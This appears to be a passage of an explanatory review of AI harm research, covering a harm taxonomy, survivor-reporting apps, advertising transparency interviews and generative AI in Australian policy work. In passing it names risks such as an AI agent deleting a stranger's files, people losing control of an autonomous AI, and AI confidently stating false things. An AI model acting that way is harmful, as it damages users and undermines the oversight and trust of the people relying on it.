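The taxonomy draws on a search that ended four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it predates most of the AI that people now use. Its classes still apply fairly well because they describe what happens to people rather than how a model works. *Back to the Communities* (2025) uses all five classes to explain the harms that can follow when image generators misrepresent a culture. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025), a guide for practitioners, has the same sub-types of allocative and quality-of-service harm.

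*Measuring What Matters* (2025) uses the taxonomy to sort existing measures of AI ethics by the type of harm they could signal. It finds 198 measures for allocative harm and 104 for representational harm. One representational measure is the percentage of a system's content that shows each social group. There may be more allocative measures partly because it is easier to count who received a loan than to measure whether a picture demeans someone. The counts do not show which type of harm is more common or more important.

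*ECHO* (2025), a method for anticipating harms with the help of the people affected, adopts the taxonomy, which it calls "prominent and highly cited". But it adds that categories are not enough, because preventing a harm requires understanding where it came from. In Robodebt, for example, a manager who had correctly predicted "economic loss" would still have had to trace it to the averaging step to remove its cause.

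The hope for a shared vocabulary has been only partly met. Khan and Prithula still maintain that no systematic or agreed list of harms exists, and propose their own, with more than 66 types. Their claim seems too strong for fairness research, where the names of the first three classes are common, but it is hard to dispute for AI as a whole. According to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), there are now dozens of AI risk taxonomies, and the latest version of MIT's repository draws on 74 frameworks. Eticas asks whether such frameworks lead to actual measurement or "stop at the catalog". Shelby and colleagues deliberately produced only a catalog, and *Measuring What Matters* has since connected some of their classes to measures that a team could run.

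The taxonomy fits AI agents less well. If an agent deletes a stranger's files, the owner loses time and perhaps money, but the allocative and quality-of-service classes are about marginalised groups and failures based on identity. The 20 sub-types also have no obvious place for the danger that people lose control of an AI system that acts on its own. A team building agents could still use the taxonomy to ask who might get hurt, but it would need to add these cases and estimate how likely and how reversible each one is.

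## Studies of technologies in use

A category such as "increased labour" can help a design team look for a kind of harm, but researchers have to study a tool in use to learn who ends up doing the extra work and why nobody planned for it. JusTech's members have done this with anti-violence apps, online advertising, generative AI in government and humanitarian aid. They look for the people and the work that a tool's designers overlooked, then ask which rule or institution could respond. Most of their evidence comes from interviews, documents and close inspection of the tools.

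### Apps for survivors of sexual violence

Some anti-violence apps call for help in an emergency, while others help a survivor record and report an assault. The market for them grew after the US government ran a competition for such apps in 2011, and again after 2017, when the #MeToo movement drew attention to how badly institutions had treated survivors. In *Whiteness in and through data protection* (2021), Shelby, Harb and Henne surveyed a range of these apps and chatbots and concluded that they challenge some forms of oppression but take a white survivor's situation as the norm.

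In this research, "whiteness" means a social arrangement that treats white people's circumstances as everyone's, whatever the race of a particular user or programmer. Data protection law can work similarly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives rights to any "identified or identifiable natural person". In *Feminist data protection*, the introduction to the journal issue that included the study, Theilen, Baur and colleagues write that this person seems to have no gender, race or class. The law therefore has trouble responding when data collection harms some groups more than others.

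That criticism is a little too strong, because the GDPR gives extra protection to data about race, health and sex life. But these provisions protect types of information, and the same information can have very different consequences for different people. Suppose two women record assaults in the same app, which encrypts both records and, with their consent, sends them to the police. One woman gets an investigation, but the other has no secure immigration status, and contact with the police could lead to her deportation. The app treats their data identically, but only one can safely use its main feature. Asking for consent doesn't solve this, since the second woman's alternative is to go without help.

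Shelby, Harb and Henne sort such problems into three dimensions that the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw set out in 1991 in her work on violence against women of colour. The structural dimension covers circumstances, such as immigration status, that make a remedy useless to some people. The political dimension covers how campaigns against sexism and campaigns against racism each neglect women who face both. The representational dimension covers popular images of victims, which affect whom people believe. An app can do very little about those images, because a police officer or manager still has to believe even a perfect record.

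*The Datafication of #MeToo*, a companion article by Henne, Shelby and Harb, examines two American tools in detail. Callisto, run by a non-profit, lets university users record an assault and compares the records to find repeat offenders. Spot is a chatbot that interviews employees about harassment and passes their reports to managers. The researchers reviewed 273 articles and 15 videos and podcasts, along with terms of use, advertisements and financial reports. Where they could, they walked through the apps screen by screen and noted what users had to do at each step. They couldn't inspect the algorithms, and because Spot is sold only to organisations, they had to study its interface from the company's own videos.

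They found that both tools turn an account of violence into data that an institution can use. The survivor does the work of producing the record, but the organisation that receives it gets much of the benefit. Sellers of similar apps promised employers fewer lawsuits and lower staff turnover. An employer who wants to avoid a lawsuit may well act on a report, but may also want to keep it quiet.

Henne and colleagues connect this to "racial capitalism", the theory that profit-making and racial inequality depend on each other. This part of the argument has less support, because most online platforms profit from their users' data, and documents about an app can't show whether survivors of colour do worse with it than white survivors. On that point the article relies on earlier research, which found that people are more likely to blame survivors of colour for their own assaults.

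Interviews with users fill part of the gap. Haimson (2026) reports on 22 interviews with transgender people of colour in the United States. They described assessing risks, dealing with people who misread their identity, and playing down their own discomfort, which Haimson calls "safety labor". Those who were visibly trans were more vulnerable. Technology helped somewhat, since people used it to share their locations and rides and to send coded messages. Henry (2024), who worked on a chatbot about image-based sexual abuse (such as sharing someone's intimate pictures without consent), also sees potential benefits in such tools, including more certainty about what to do next.

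These results support changing the tools rather than abandoning them. Callisto already lets people record an assault and consider their options before they go to the police. Regulators could also make fuller use of existing rules. According to Transport Scotland's *Ethical issues*, most safety apps require access to a user's files, contacts, camera and microphone to work fully. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more data than they need and to assess high-risk uses in advance. Regulators could require these assessments to consider women who can't safely call the police.

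### Time and accountability in online advertising

People who see a targeted advertisement rarely learn why it was shown to them. As the page loads, software guesses their characteristics from their past activity, and advertisers bid for the space. *Unblackboxing How Sociotemporalities Inform AI Accountability* (Hardcastle, Henne and colleagues, 2025) revisits a project that tried to make this process visible. Its researchers designed TATE, a data format that would record the organisations, actions and data behind an advertisement in a form other software could read. They meant it as a prompt for discussion rather than a finished product. Between 2016 and 2018 they presented it to 24 people from advertising technology, publishing, policy, NGOs and research, and asked who might use it. The interviews were probably part of the doctoral research for Hardcastle's *A Sociotechnical Exploration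 of Online Behavioural Tracking and Advertising Technologies and Practices* (2019).

In 2024 the team re-examined the interviews for "sociotemporalities", which are shared stories about time, such as the belief that technology moves too fast for law, and time structures, such as deadlines and the order of events. The resulting article appeared online in 2025 and in the February 2026 issue of *Social Science Computer Review*. Five of its six authors, including Henne and Harb, gave JusTech as an affiliation.

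Many interviewees said that technology changes faster than regulators can understand it and write rules, which scholars call the pacing problem. One warned that a framework could be obsolete by the time it reached the regulator. Another thought TATE itself had come late, because voice assistants were already collecting data in new ways. But some wanted to wait longer. A policy specialist imagined that the "dodgy little companies" would eventually disappear, leaving a few large, competent firms, and that this might be the time to regulate. By then, though, those firms may be powerful enough to resist regulation, so these beliefs together leave no good time to act.

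Time also affected who could hold anyone to account. A publisher pointed out that tools like TATE shift responsibility to web users who already lack time and expertise. Publishers were also short of time because the GDPR would apply from May 2018. One had a team preparing for that date and expected to welcome something like TATE only afterwards. Interviewees thought the deadline was hardest on small firms. Large firms could afford to meet formal requirements without changing much, the kind of ritualism that worries Henne.

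Many interviewees therefore considered transparency impractical unless a company could sell it as a service. They suggested other ideas, and Hardcastle and colleagues later checked how these had fared.

| Idea | Interviewees' view in 2016–18 | Situation by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers deal directly with readers, for example through subscriptions | Practical | News companies pursued subscriptions, and firms collected more data from their own visitors |
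| Users receive small payments for clicking on advertisements | Practical | Few people took it up |
| Users tell advertisers what they want to see | Practical | The industry dropped it |
| Authorities use competition law against dominant firms | Practical | Results were mixed, and a few firms still dominate |
| Browsers signal that a user refuses tracking | Impractical | The Do Not Track standard failed, but a successor, Global Privacy Control, is gaining ground |

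Of the ideas the interviewees favoured as practical, only direct relationships with readers clearly took off, and these came with more tracking by the sites themselves. Most websites ignored the browser signal Do Not Track because nothing obliged them to respect it. California law now gives legal force to a very similar signal, Global Privacy Control, and in 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid US$1.2 million to settle a case that partly concerned its failure to honour it. This contrast fits Henne's doubts about self-regulation.

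The pacing problem is also less serious than it sounds for some rules. A rule about cookies goes out of date when companies stop using cookies, but a ban on showing well-paid jobs mainly to men would apply to whatever software did the targeting.

The study is less convincing on how much time mattered, because interviewees also had financial reasons to dislike TATE. One said profit comes from knowing something other people don't, and another thought the tool would wipe out some businesses. The phrase "too fast to regulate" may have been a polite way of protecting revenue. Hardcastle and colleagues describe time and economics as entangled, which is plausible but doesn't help a regulator decide which to tackle first. They also suggest that a different GDPR timetable might have given small firms time to try more transparent models. Nobody can test that now, and companies already had two years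 between the law's adoption and its application.

### Generative AI in the public service

For *The future of Generative AI in policy work* (2025), Hart, Dickinson and colleagues asked senior Australian public servants how their agencies were using generative AI and what they expected from it. The study is only partly JusTech's work. UNSW Canberra's project page lists Helen Dickinson as chief investigator and Henne as a team member.

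Between November 2024 and January 2025, the researchers held 32 online interviews with 37 executives from 22 state, territory and federal bodies. The interviews lasted 33 minutes on average. They found participants through public information, professional networks and referrals from other interviewees.

Most of the executives expected AI to support public servants rather than replace them. They hoped it would take over dull, repetitive work and leave people more time for complex problems and for groups that services had neglected. Some agencies already used it to take minutes, draft briefs, summarise public submissions and spot inconsistencies between policies and laws. Enthusiasts wanted to completely rethink how governments make policy, and doubted that small pilot projects would achieve that. Others thought the technology was overhyped.

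They also named many risks. AI systems can state false things confidently, and can repeat past discrimination against women, disabled people and First Nations people. Foreign vendors control the models, may process Australian data overseas and can raise their prices. Data centres use a lot of energy and water, a particular concern in a dry country. Robodebt had made some executives wary of new technology, although one stressed that most of the scheme's problems were human. Another admitted to paying for ChatGPT and using it for work on a personal iPad. Approved tools often seemed weaker than the ones people had at home, and managers can't check the results of AI use they don't know about.

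The usual safeguard was "a human in the loop", meaning that a person checks what the software produces and remains responsible for the decision. Checking takes time, which is easy to leave out of a business case. If AI cuts the time needed to draft a brief from three hours to one, but checking the draft takes 90 minutes, the agency saves only half an hour. A busy official can save two hours by skipping the check. One interviewee described the temptation to defer to the software because "maybe it knows something that I don't".

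Checking also takes expertise, which officials have traditionally built as juniors by taking minutes and writing first drafts. Interviewees said experienced staff were increasingly doing these tasks themselves with AI. An agency could therefore save time for years while training fewer of the people it will need to catch the software's mistakes. This is probably the study's most useful finding, because a productivity trial of a few months would miss it.

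Executives were most comfortable with using AI in internal administration, away from the public. That is a sensible place to start, but it isn't always safe. Robodebt also began as an internal proposal. If an AI summary of public submissions leaves out an unusual complaint, the omission could change a policy even if no citizen deals with an AI system.

Hart and colleagues recommend that governments decide what they want AI for, measure its value, record how it contributed to policy and rethink training at every level. They say little about who would ensure that agencies did this. Their sample also leaves out junior staff and the public, who could suffer many of the harms. Some of the interviewees' answers are out of date. They doubted that AI could come up with new ideas, but current systems produce original research. Better models make the training problem worse, because they can do more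 of a junior official's job.

### Humanitarian aid and digital welfare

Harb's doctoral research dealt with the repair work behind digital humanitarian aid in Lebanon. "Repair" here means the everyday effort of keeping a system going when it breaks down or doesn't fit people's circumstances, another kind of work that rarely appears in a project's accounts.

After Lebanon's financial system collapsed in 2019, banks restricted withdrawals and the currency lost more than 90% of its value. Suppose an aid agency loads money onto a family's bank card, but the nearest cash machine is empty. The agency's database shows a successful payment, but someone still has to find a machine that works, pay for the journey and perhaps call a helpline. The agency could pay for that work and count a payment as complete only when the family has the cash.

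Henne and Harb have also worked on a book, *Digital Welfare States*, about the use of such systems in social security. It is unclear from the public record whether the book has been published.

### How much small studies can show

None of these studies can show how common a harm is. The advertising researchers chose their 24 interviewees for their knowledge and followed up referrals, which tend to lead to people who know and resemble one another. Even if they had chosen the 24 at random and six had reported some problem, the true share in the industry could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 45%. Their way of choosing people makes the uncertainty larger.

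Small samples are better for discovering that a problem exists. If a problem affects a share *p* of a group, the chance that *n* random interviews include at least one affected person is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 24 interviews, the chance is 92% for a problem that affects one person in ten, but only 21% for one that affects one in a hundred. Interviewers can improve those odds by seeking out the people most at risk, but they should not then treat those people as typical.

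A single case can also refute a general claim. If a company says everyone can safely use its reporting app, one person who can't proves it wrong. Interviews can show why something happens, too. A count of unauthorised AI use in government would not reveal that staff found the approved tools too limited.

Lam (2023) collected more than 500,000 online advertisements, along with users' views of them and records of their clicks. Targeted advertisements performed better, but people began to get used to different ones within a week. A large study can measure effects like these, which 24 interviews could not, but the click records don't show why a publisher who disliked tracking felt unable to give it up.

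A regulator needs to know more about how common a problem is when the remedy is more disruptive. A few credible cases can justify letting survivors save evidence without sending it to anyone, because this causes little disruption. Changing the timetable of a law that covers companies across Europe would be far more disruptive, so a regulator should want a proper survey first.
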